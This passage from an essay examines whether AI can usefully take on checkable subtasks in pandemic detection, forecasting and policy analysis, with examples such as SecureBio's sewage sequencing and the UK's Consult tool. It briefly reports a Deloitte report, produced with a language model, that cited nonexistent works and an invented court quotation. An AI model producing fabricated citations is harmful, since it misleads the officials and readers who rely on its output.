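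The Nucleic Acid Observatory is the best-documented attempt to find them. It began at MIT, and SecureBio, the nonprofit that runs it, now calls it SecureBio Detection (SecureBio, 2026). It has worked on three kinds of search.

The simplest method compares each sequencing read with the genomes of known viruses and automatically raises an alert if the read matches a virus on a list of dangerous pathogens. This works like a PCR test for hundreds of viruses at once.

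Another search looks for sequences that are becoming more common. If a sequence turns up 5 times one week, then 10, 20 and 40 times, something is probably spreading, even if nobody knows what it is. This is the most general method because it depends only on the spread, but it needs a lot of data and can raise false alarms. For instance, tomato mosaic virus appeared in one Missouri city's sewage mainly late in the growing season, so a program that checked only for growth would have mistaken it for an outbreak.

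The third search looks for signs of genetic engineering, such as a piece of a known virus joined to a sequence that doesn't belong there. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that this search found a harmless engineered cytomegalovirus from vaccine development at one of the sites. Earlier finds included common laboratory tools derived from HIV. Each time, the software correctly identified the sequence as engineered, but someone still had to find out where it came from and whether it mattered. In late 2025 the system routinely looked for known pathogens and genetic engineering, while the search for unexplained growth was still a research project.

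### How many people are infected before the alarm

The sensitivity of sequencing depends mostly on the sequencing depth, n, which is the number of reads per week, and the virus's relative abundance, which is the share of all reads that come from it. Let r be the relative abundance in a week when 1 percent of the population catches the virus.

If a share i of the population catches it in some week, the relative abundance is about 100 · r · i, so the sample contains about 100 · r · i · n reads from the virus. Adding up the weeks since the outbreak began gives 100 · r · c · n reads, where c is the share of the population infected so far. If the alarm goes off after T reads, that happens when

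c = T / (100 · r · n).

This formula is rearranged from one in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues. It doesn't include the speed of the outbreak, because a slower virus takes longer to produce the same number of reads.

Suppose r is one in 10 million, which is plausible for the virus that causes COVID-19, and the alarm needs 100 reads. With a billion reads a week, c is 1 percent, so in a city of a million people, 10,000 would have caught the virus before the alarm. With 10 billion reads a week, the number falls to 1,000.

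But r varies enormously. Grimm and colleagues estimated it from three American sewage studies, after correcting for how many people had COVID-19 at the time. The infected share in the table comes from applying the formula to their estimates. The yearly costs are their figures for one site and an alarm at 100 reads.

| Study, by lead author | r | Share infected before the alarm, with a billion reads a week | Cost to detect at 1% infected | Cost to detect at 0.01% infected |
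| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crits-Christoph | 1 in 4 million | 0.4% | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Rothman | 1 in 17 million | 1.7% | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Spurbeck | 1 in 2.6 billion | No alarm | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

With the methods and sewers of the last study, a billion reads a week would produce fewer than 40 reads from the virus even after the whole city had caught it. The differences probably come from laboratory methods and from the sewers, such as how much rainwater they carry, but the study doesn't show how much each contributes.

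The type of virus also matters. Detecting norovirus, which spreads through feces, would cost only $52,200 to $141,000 a year with 1 percent of people infected. Influenza is so scarce in sewage that none of the studies found any reads of it without special preparation.

Laboratories can prepare a sample with probes that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses. With probes for about 40 respiratory viruses, the cost of detecting the COVID-19 virus when 0.01 percent of people are infected fell from $1.98 million to $69,100 in one study and from $7.87 million to $287,000 in another. But the probes are made for known viruses, and Grimm and colleagues warn that they may make unknown ones harder to detect. In *Testing wastewater for public health*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes sequencing with and without probes side by side, which seems sensible if there is funding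 for both.

The formula also assumes that someone recognizes the 100 reads. A computer does that in seconds for a known virus, but 100 reads from an unknown virus could be in the data for weeks without anyone noticing that they belong together.

### Airplanes and noses

Choosing a better sample can greatly reduce the sequencing needed to detect a virus. *New preprint* (McLaren, 2026) describes a comparison of airplane sewage from Boston's airport with city sewage from a nearby treatment plant. Human viruses were typically about 13 times as abundant in the airplane sewage, apparently because it hadn't passed through miles of pipes full of bacteria. If 1 person in 1,000 has COVID-19, the sequencing needed to detect the virus would cost about $75 with airplane sewage, compared with $1,000 with city sewage. The analysis covers four days of samples from one airport. An airplane sample also contains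 waste from far fewer people than a city sample, so it is more likely to miss a rare infection.

Nasal swabs involve a more extreme version of the same tradeoff. If 1 percent of the population caught COVID-19 in a given week, about one sequencing read in 5,000 from a pool of swabs from 200 people might come from the virus, which is roughly 2,000 times its share in sewage. But more sequencing can't help if nobody in the pool is infected. If 1 person in 1,000 is infected, a pool of 200 includes at least one infected person only 18 percent of the time, and a pool of 30 only 3 percent of the time.

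The think tank IFP has proposed that the United States combine several kinds of samples. The plan would spend $44 million on swabbing travelers at 20 airports, which IFP estimates would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015 percent of air travelers had caught it. It would spend another $10 million on testing airplane sewage at six airports, which IFP estimates would detect the virus before 0.04 percent had caught it, and $26 million on sequencing samples from patients that had tested negative for known diseases. The detection estimates come from simulations. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* observes that officials planning such systems lack evidence on their cost and performance, which limits investment.

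### What the pilots have found

The Observatory and its partners now have some results from sequencing sewage. The *2025 annual report* (2026) from Lungfish, a partner group, describes weekly sampling at 30 sites in 11 US states. At the group's first site, in Columbia, Missouri, sequencing found the expected COVID-19 and influenza A viruses, but also influenza C, H5N1 bird flu and hepatitis A.

By March 2026, the network had detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single patient in an area of more than a million people. These results don't establish the network's sensitivity, because SecureBio hasn't yet counted the measles cases in its areas that the sequencing missed. Detecting 21 outbreaks would be excellent if 25 were detectable, but poor if 500 were.

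The network also found mumps downstream of an international airport. The virus didn't match the strains in circulation or the American vaccine, but it exactly matched a vaccine strain that other countries use. The likely source was a traveler who had just been vaccinated. A PCR test for mumps might have shown only that the virus was present, and the health department could have spent days looking for a sick patient when there probably wasn't one.

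The network's main weakness is speed. Its fastest result took seven days from sample to notice. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* gives fourteen days as the current figure and announces a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut it to three. If infections double every four days, an outbreak that had reached 1 percent of a city on the day of sampling would reach about 11 percent after fourteen days, but only 1.7 percent after three. The network would need almost seven times as many reads to get the same benefit from deeper sequencing.

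The grant will also raise average output to 80 billion read pairs a week. At the usual billion per sample, that is about 80 samples, so the money will pay for wider coverage more than greater depth. Most of the time savings are supposed to come from transport, laboratory automation and faster data processing, not new research.

### Where language models have helped

Ordinary programs and narrow classifiers already do most of the detecting in both methods. They match sequencing reads to known genomes, sort articles by disease and place, and raise alerts when something on a list appears. Language models have mostly taken over the next step, deciding which flagged items a person should review.

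SecureBio's software flags a small fraction of genetic sequencing reads for expert review, but as the number of reads grew, the experts risked having more flagged reads than they could handle. The group now gives the flagged reads to leading AI models, along with notes on each read, written criteria, and access to a public search tool for genetic sequences. The models settle the clear cases, which has cut the experts' work by about 80 percent.

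This is close to what the advocates of decomposition had in mind. The models are general, but the task is narrow, and an expert can redo any case. However, the 80 percent figure measures only the work saved, and a model that dismissed everything would save 100 percent. SecureBio does not report how often the models dismissed something an expert would have kept, which it could measure with planted cases or a random audit of the dismissed reads. It plans to attack its own system to look for weaknesses, and to test whether the laboratory work systematically misses any class of virus.

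Researchers have also tried language models on reports. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* had models read social media posts about eye infections and judge how likely, large and severe an outbreak was. To score the models, the researchers first used a program to generate artificial posts with known answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, tested forecasts of monthly case counts using Chinese data going back to 2009. These forecasts are easy to check because the real count comes in soon afterward. Both studies covered familiar diseases.

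IFP proposes a longer chain of tasks for detecting unfamiliar pathogens. In its example, a program trained on months of past data flags a few hundred unusual genetic sequences among billions. Another model predicts the shape of the protein each one encodes, and an AI agent investigates further and dismisses most of them. One sequence matches no known pathogen, but its protein resembles the one that influenza uses to enter cells, so the agent passes it to a person. Each step is plausible, but nobody has measured how well the whole chain works.

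### Why a new pathogen is hard to test for

Flu is a good disease for testing a detector because it comes back every year and laboratories count the cases. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* scored HealthMap and EIOS by comparing the outbreaks they detected with laboratory data on flu. It counted a detection as timely if it came within two weeks of the outbreak's real start. For a new pathogen, there are no such data and no labeled examples to train a detector on.

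The Observatory's staff tested the software by adding viral particles with engineered genomes to raw sewage. It flagged 79 to 89 percent as many reads as a perfect detector would have. That is a strong result for those particles, but people can only plant the kinds of threat they have thought of. The value of r for a new virus also depends on how much of it patients shed, which nobody can know before people are infected.

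Confirming a new virus also takes longer. A laboratory that suspects measles can run an existing test the same day. For a new virus, it first has to assemble enough of the genome from scattered reads, then design a PCR test and make sure the test doesn't react to something harmless. Doctors then have to find a patient, but if the disease has mild early symptoms or a long silent period, as HIV does, everyone infected may still look healthy.

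Missed outbreaks are the hardest errors to count. The Robert Koch Institute scored EIOS on 20 threats that somebody had already reported, so an outbreak that died out unnoticed in a remote district would not have lowered the score.

Comparing the outbreaks found by two detectors gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose clinics find 30 outbreaks, sewage sequencing finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. Sequencing caught a third of the outbreaks that clinics found. If it catches a third of all outbreaks, there were about 60, of which 40 are on at least one list and 20 are on neither. The estimate is only good if the two detectors miss outbreaks independently, but a village with no clinic often has no sewer either, so both would miss an outbreak there. The method also requires dozens of outbreaks, and there have been far too few new pandemic viruses to use it on them.

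### When a weak signal is enough

Suppose sequencing an airport's sewage turns up 100 reads from an unknown virus that seems related to a dangerous one. Testing more samples would take a week. Restricting flights now would cost $1 billion, and if the outbreak is real, waiting a week would cost an extra $30 billion. By the same formula as for accusing a state of cheating, officials should act now if the probability of a real outbreak is above 1/31 (about 3 percent).

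One expert may put the probability at 2 percent and another at 5, and they would then give opposite advice. No past record can show which of them judges such cases better. The $30 billion figure is no more certain, because it depends on how deadly the virus is and how fast it spreads, which the extra week of testing is supposed to reveal.

Assessment is the step that is hard to split. A coordinator could assign the probability, the severity and the cost of restrictions to separate teams, but each team would need the others' answers. The amount of evidence officials need depends on which response they are considering. Whether a response would still work depends on how far the virus has spread, and the best estimate of that comes from the same doubtful reads.

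Officials can put off the hardest choice by taking cheap steps first. They can sequence the sample again, test sewage from the cities where the flights began, and ask hospitals to check patients with unexplained pneumonia. A government can write rules in advance for when each step begins, and a simple program can apply them. The rules are less useful if the answer is still unclear after these steps, and if the outbreak is real, each day spent on the steps gives it more time to spread.

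Whether officials act also depends on how credible they find the source of a warning. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* lists cost, detection capability, and credibility with the people who can order a response among the ways sampling methods differ. A sick patient with a positive test is probably more persuasive than a few reads from a sewer, even if the statistical evidence is equally strong. The treatment plants that supply the sewage have little to gain from publicity and a lot to lose, so they generally want to review data before anyone publishes it.

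Routine alerts don't necessarily prepare officials for this choice. The Robert Koch Institute reported more than 200 relevant signals in six months, about eight a week, but only two of the six officers asked agreed that the signals found through EIOS led to public health action. Most of the signals presumably needed no action in Germany, so an officer who has correctly set aside 200 of them has had little practice recognizing one that justifies closing an airport.

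## Analyzing policy

Closing an airport is a policy choice, and officials rarely make such choices without first asking analysts to study them. In spring 2026, for instance, the UK government was considering whether to restrict children's use of social media. That kind of analysis can be split into seven steps.

| Step | Example | How someone can check the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Gather evidence | Find studies of social media and sleep | Look up each reference |
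| 2. Summarize it | Condense 200 studies into ten pages | Compare sample sentences with the studies |
| 3. Sort public comments | Count how many people mention addiction | Have other people sort the same comments |
| 4. Forecast effects | Estimate how many children would get around a ban | Wait and count, if the ban becomes law |
| 5. Draft options | Write the text of a ban, and of a limit on addictive features | Have lawyers look for gaps and conflicts |
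| 6. Weigh the options | Compare less bullying with lost friendships | No agreed method |
| 7. Recommend one | Advise the minister | No agreed method |

### References that don't exist

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government about the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cost about 440,000 Australian dollars. Chris Rudge, a university researcher, noticed that some of the works it cited didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model to help produce the report, and agreed to refund part of the fee.

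References are among the easiest things in a policy report to check. One person could look up 150 of them in about 12 hours, at five minutes each, and a simple program that searches library catalogs could do most of the work overnight. Neither the firm nor the department seems to have checked them before publication. Making a subtask checkable doesn't prevent errors if everyone involved assumes someone else has checked it.

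The government department said that the corrections didn't affect the recommendations. If that's true, the invented works can't have given the recommendations much support. Checking whether each real source supports the sentence that cites it is more useful. A catalog search can't show this, so somebody has to read the source, which takes longer.

Summaries need the same slow check. At its peak, 5,330 UK officials used Redbox, a government AI tool for summarizing documents and drafting notes. That figure measures the tool's popularity, but not how often its summaries left out something important.

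### Sorting public comments

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its engineers built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. For each question, Consult proposes a list of common themes, which officials edit. A language model then assigns one or more themes to each response, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

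Consult's first live test was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as injections, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organizations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) describe how six officials reviewed the responses with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with. The officials changed nothing in 60 percent of responses and took a median of 23 seconds per response.

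The engineers also calculated an F1 score, which penalizes both wrong themes and missing ones. Suppose an official assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A. Everything Consult assigned is right (a precision of 1), but it found only half of the themes (a recall of 0.5). The score is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2 · 1 · 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

Consult's average score in Scotland was 0.76. Later tests gave higher scores and compared them with how well two people, or two groups, agreed.

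| Consultation | Consult and people | People and other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits and employment support | 0.816 | 0.710 |

In the benefits test, by far the most thorough, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concludes that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with one another.

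That comparison is biased in Consult's favor, because the reviewers started from Consult's labels. Suppose two reviewers each change a different fifth of the labels. Each then matches Consult on 80 percent of the responses, but they match each other on only 60 percent. Consult would look more reliable than the reviewers even if every change was an improvement. A fairer test would have people label the responses without seeing Consult's labels.

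The results for responses from a campaign about disability payments also suggest that the score depends on more than the tool. In the first round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second round, it scored about 0.86 against one reviewer. The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging, but such a large jump on the same kind of response is hard to explain unless the themes changed between rounds or the second-round reviewer was more willing to accept what they saw.

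Another popular figure comes from the water review. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. Agreeing with either of two groups is easier than agreeing with one. If the agreements were independent, a third group of people that agreed with each of these two 55 percent of the time would agree with at least one of them about 80 percent of the time.

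Still, the F1 scores suggest that Consult sorts responses about as well as people do, and it is much cheaper. It sorted more than 50,000 responses for the water review in about two hours, for £240. Experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The government hopes to save a projected 75,000 days of work a year this way.

In May 2025 the UK government promised that officials would always review the themes and how Consult had sorted responses into them. In Scotland this meant reading every response. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds each, officials could read about 3,400 responses, or 7 percent of those in the water review, in 22 hours. A random audit of that size can be enough, as long as someone follows up on the errors.

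### What the count leaves out

Consult was weakest when a response didn't fit any theme on the list. The Scottish reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, compared with 47 times for Consult. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes, and they later found that most of these responses fit themes that Consult had originally listed but that were lost when the list was shortened.

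Agreeing on the list was also the hardest part for the officials. They went through several rounds of edits, and Makinson and colleagues report that each was as difficult as the last. Checking the labels afterward was quicker.

The evaluation plays down errors in individual labels because policymakers care more about which themes are most common, and it describes the rankings as nearly identical. But on the question it uses as an illustration, Consult and the reviewers disagreed about the most common theme, though they had the same top three. Consult assigned 318 responses to theme A and 277 to theme B, while the reviewers assigned 250 to A and 329 to B.

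People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so it isn't an opinion poll. Its main value may be one letter from a charity or an engineer pointing out a problem that nobody in government had thought of. In the 2026 consultation on children and social media, officials used Consult for the main questionnaire, which received 24,534 responses, but they read 279 individual emails themselves. The *Summary of evidence document* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explains that many of these emails came from organizations with unusual knowledge, and it sometimes highlights a point that only one of them made.

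To save time, the officials based their themes on an interim run of Consult on about 12,000 responses. They had the software flag later responses, and they read those that contained new evidence and fitted no theme. The consultation closed on May 26, and the government announced its first decisions on June 15. Reading every response by hand would probably have taken months.

### Forecasting what a policy would do

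AI forecasting improved quickly in 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

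Cassi's system splits forecasting into steps. It breaks each question into subquestions, searches for current information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. This works partly because forecasters can test every version of such a system against events with known outcomes.

The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with people. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

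A second problem is that forecasters are given the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August. At least 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it. Anyone who copied the price would therefore have ranked near the top, but a government considering a new policy usually has no market price to copy.

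Contests with live human opponents avoid the first problem, and their results are also close. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points.

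People still held the top four individual places in that comparison. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, much worse than the team of the best ten, so adding more forecasters doesn't make up for failing to choose good ones. In 2025, de Neufville argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political and social questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support his new view.

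Most of these questions are about what will happen, but policymakers need to know what would happen if they did one thing instead of another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year before the essay, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the essay believed in late 2026 that AI systems were still behind superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was preparing a better test.

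Even perfect conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose that severe and mild outbreaks are equally likely, and that restricting flights cuts deaths by a fifth in either case. A severe outbreak kills 10,000 people without restrictions and 8,000 with them, and a mild one kills 1,000 or 800. The government restricts flights in 90 percent of severe outbreaks but only 10 percent of mild ones. The correct forecasts are then

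- with restrictions: 0.9 · 8,000 + 0.1 · 800 = 7,280 deaths
- without restrictions: 0.1 · 10,000 + 0.9 · 1,000 = 1,900 deaths.

A minister who compared these two numbers would conclude that restrictions kill thousands of people. Both forecasts would score well against actual outcomes, because the government restricts flights mostly when things are bad. The minister needs an estimate of the restrictions' effect. A randomized trial can provide one for some policies, such as a new way of teaching reading, but governments can't assign pandemics at random.

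### Looking for common ground

Another narrow task is to write a statement that people who disagree can all accept. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a divisive question about British public policy. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system returned the statement with the best overall predicted ranking. The members criticized it, and the system revised it.

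Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms without losing the majority's support. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to resemble the British population.

This subtask has an unusually direct check, since the members can say whether they accept the statement. But the system optimizes for their approval, and Drexler saw the same danger in rewarding advisers for being persuasive. A vague statement may win more approval than a precise one, and because the system doesn't check facts, a group can unanimously accept something false. A statement that both sides like also doesn't settle what a law should require.

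### Drafting rules by machine

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft federal regulations, which cover matters such as aircraft safety and gas pipelines. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He told colleagues, "We want good enough," and said they didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one.

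At a demonstration the month before, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The rest of such a notice explains and justifies the rule, and staff recalled the presenter calling much of that material "word salad".

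That explanation matters more than he suggested. American agencies must show that they reached a rule through reasoned decision-making, and a court can strike down the rule if they didn't. If an agency chooses a rule and then has a model write plausible reasons for it, a reader can't tell from the document why the agency chose it. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, told ProPublica that agencies should try such tools, but with a lot of skepticism.

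Under the plan, staff would mostly proofread. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Faster production would send more work to fewer checkers, as with the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Proofreaders would also have trouble noticing what a draft omits, such as a type of train that the rule should cover.

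When the story appeared, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but hadn't published it, so outsiders couldn't compare the draft with the work of experienced rule writers. A fair test would give a model and a team of experts the same past assignments, then ask lawyers to look for errors in the drafts without knowing which were the model's.

### Why weighing is different

In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, distinguished "wicked" problems from tame ones such as a chess puzzle. By "wicked" they meant stubborn and tricky. They listed ten features of wicked problems, three of which make policy analysis particularly awkward to split up.

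The way people define a wicked problem already favors certain solutions. Blaming crime on too few police suggests hiring more, while blaming it on a lack of jobs suggests creating some. Respondents to the social media consultation likewise blamed addictive design, criminals who target children, weak regulation and parents who don't supervise. These explanations may all be partly true, but each calls for a different law. A coordinator therefore can't finish defining the problem before delegating the search for solutions.

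Policy analysis also has no clear endpoint, because an analyst can always look for another side effect. Analysts stop when the money runs out or the minister needs an answer. When the work is split into a tree of subtasks, somebody has to set a budget for each branch without knowing what more work on the neglected branches would have revealed.

Finally, there is no test of whether the answer was right. A law has effects for decades, and some of those effects change how people judge the others. Rittel and Webber add that every attempt counts, because a government that builds a highway can't take it back and try again under the same conditions. People also judge the results by different standards. One parent may think a ban worked because her son sleeps more, while another thinks it failed because her daughter lost touch with her friends.

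### What budget offices can score

Some policy claims can be tested, and budget offices depend on this. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost, usually over ten years, before Congress votes on them. It also publishes reviews that compare its projections of total revenue and spending with the actual figures. Those reviews can show whether the office is usually too optimistic, and by how much.

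The office can do this because it follows conventions that answer the questions Rittel and Webber thought had no settled answer. The conventions define the problem as a bill's effect on the federal budget, compared with what current law would produce. They also set which years count, so the analysts know when to stop. The test is still incomplete because, after a bill passes, nobody can observe what spending would have been without it. Errors are therefore easier to find in the overall projections than in the estimate for a single law.

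Conventions like these can decide the answer, though, even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a program costs £2 billion in the first year and saves £300 million a year from the fourth year on. Over ten years it saves £2.1 billion, so it comes out £100 million ahead. Over five years it saves only £600 million, a net loss of £1.4 billion.

The discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one, can matter even more. A benefit of £1 billion in 50 years is worth about £608 million today at 1 percent a year, but only £87 million at 5 percent. Economists can inform the choice of rate with evidence such as market interest rates, but part of it is a judgment about how much people alive now owe to future generations.

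Rittel and Webber were therefore too sweeping if they meant that nothing within a wicked problem can be tested. An AI system could estimate a program's cost, and auditors could score a hundred such estimates. Their argument still holds for weighing cost against everything else. Scoring only one part is also risky. A minister who sees "£1.4 billion" beside "some children may feel less lonely" is likely to give the number more weight simply because somebody could calculate it.

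### Value judgments in small choices

Steps 6 and 7 still involve value judgments after the work is split. Some of those judgments move into earlier steps, where they look like technical settings.

The list of themes, for example, can determine the headline finding. Suppose 1,000 people respond to a consultation, and 350 ask for a ban, 250 for limits on addictive design and 200 for better age checks. If each request is a theme, the ban comes first. If the list combines the last two as "stricter rules for platforms", that theme comes first with 450, assuming nobody asked for both. A tool could assign every response correctly under either list and get an F1 score of 1 both times, so the score wouldn't show that the choice of list changed the result.

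Officials make choices like this when they draw up real lists. In Scotland, they split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one theme for each. In the social media consultation, they discarded themes they considered irrelevant or repetitive. One theme in the final list, under the question about benefits, is that oversight by parents or teachers is key. DSIT notes in its description that most of these responses said there was no benefit to children being on social media. A separate theme covers people who saw little or no benefit, so anyone who counted only that theme would miss some of them. This probably happened innocently as officials tidied the list, and readers can spot it only because DSIT published the descriptions.

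The benefits consultation included a partial check of whether its list of themes left people out. Reviewers marked responses as fitting none of the themes at almost the same rate for people who reported a disability (4.41 percent) as for those who didn't (4.39 percent). This is good evidence that the list didn't leave out disabled people's views, but it can't show whether the list merged sharp complaints into milder themes.

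An official who read everything alone would make the same kinds of choices, and might never write them down. Splitting the work at least leaves a list that others can criticize. Trying other lists is also cheap. At £240 a run, a government could have people who disagree draw up ten different lists, sort 50,000 responses under each for a total of £2,400, and publish which conclusions change. This would show ministers where the choice of list matters, but not which list is best.

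A missing option is harder to recover than a missing theme. An analyst or a model given three options can compare them without error and still miss a fourth that an official dropped as unrealistic. The public comments may not mention it either, because the consultation asked only about the other three. The people most likely to notice the omission are those who would have gained from the option, so a government that wants to catch such gaps should publish its list of options before the analysis begins, when adding one is still easy.

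## Whether the parts that resist splitting matter most

Each of the four kinds of work includes a step that a coordinator can't hand out as narrow, checkable subtasks. Somebody still has to get hospitals to install the patch, judge whether a state has cheated, decide about the airport or choose between policies. Critics of decomposition argue that the harder a step is to split off and check, the more the outcome depends on it.

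People often defend this claim with evidence that shows only that some important steps resist splitting. That weaker claim is hard to dispute by now, but it would be true even if hard-to-split and easy-to-split steps mattered equally on average. In that case, AI systems that did the easy-to-split steps well could still prevent many disasters. If the stronger claim is true, these systems would mostly produce warnings that nobody acts on and patches that nobody installs.

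In this section, a step matters to the extent that doing it better would change the outcome. A step can be necessary without mattering. A lamp needs a fuse, but if the fuse never fails, a better one won't make the lamp work any better.

### Speed and success

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors would speed up a program less than people hoped, because part of the work can't be shared out. If a share a of the work runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole runs

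1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

times faster. When 80 percent of the work runs 100 times faster, the whole runs 4.8 times faster. Even if that 80 percent took no time at all, the whole would run only 5 times faster.

Suppose a health agency takes ten days to respond to a possible outbreak: eight to read reports and test samples, and two to decide what to do. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, the eight days shrink to about two hours. Deciding now takes 96 percent of the agency's time, up from 20 percent, although the officials decide as they did before. Almost any further time savings would have to come from faster decisions, but those could save at most two days, compared with the nearly eight that AI has already saved.

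Amdahl's law is about speed. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 is more useful for success and failure. In its simplest form, a product works only if every step goes right, so multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the overall chance. The table applies this to a task with nine easy steps and one hard one.

| Chance of success at each easy step | Whole task, hard step at 50% | Whole task, hard step at 90% | Whole task, hard step at 100% |
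| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 19% | 35% | 39% |
| 99% | 46% | 82% | 91% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

Raising the nine easy steps to 99 percent would lift the overall success rate from 19 percent to 46 percent, while making the hard step perfect instead would lift it to 39 percent. Once the easy steps are at 99 percent, perfecting them would add only 4 more points, while raising the hard step to 90 percent would add about 36.

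If P is the chance that the whole task succeeds and q is the chance that one step does, a small increase in q raises P by P/q times as much, so P is most sensitive to the step with the lowest q. A step that nobody can check but that usually goes well matters less than an easily checked step that usually fails. In this model, the critics are right only if the steps that resist splitting are also the most likely to fail.

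*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) recounts that the theory is named after the part that caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986, a defective seal called an O-ring. The seal cost very little compared with the shuttle. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather might make the seals fail, but NASA objected and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The danger was known in time to stop the launch, so the step that failed was the decision to go ahead.

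### Weak links in the economy

Economists have used the same reasoning to estimate how much AI will speed up growth. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so even if most tasks had unlimited output, the rest would still limit the total. If σ is one half, the formula becomes Y = 1/Σ(1/Yᵢ), which is Amdahl's law again.

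Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of US business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. This suggests that splitting off one more step for a machine to do is worth more than speeding up the steps machines already do. The estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each year.

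In their forecast, if automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. If that is right, the parts that resist splitting may be decisive for only a few years.

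Automating the easy steps can also affect how well people do the hard ones. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, whose qualities multiply to give the quality of the final product. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. An official with ten hours for ten tasks could spend all ten hours on the last one if machines did the other nine. This is a strong argument for decomposition if the number of cases stays the same. For the volunteers who maintain open-source software, the number of flaws to fix rose, and they did not get more time for each.

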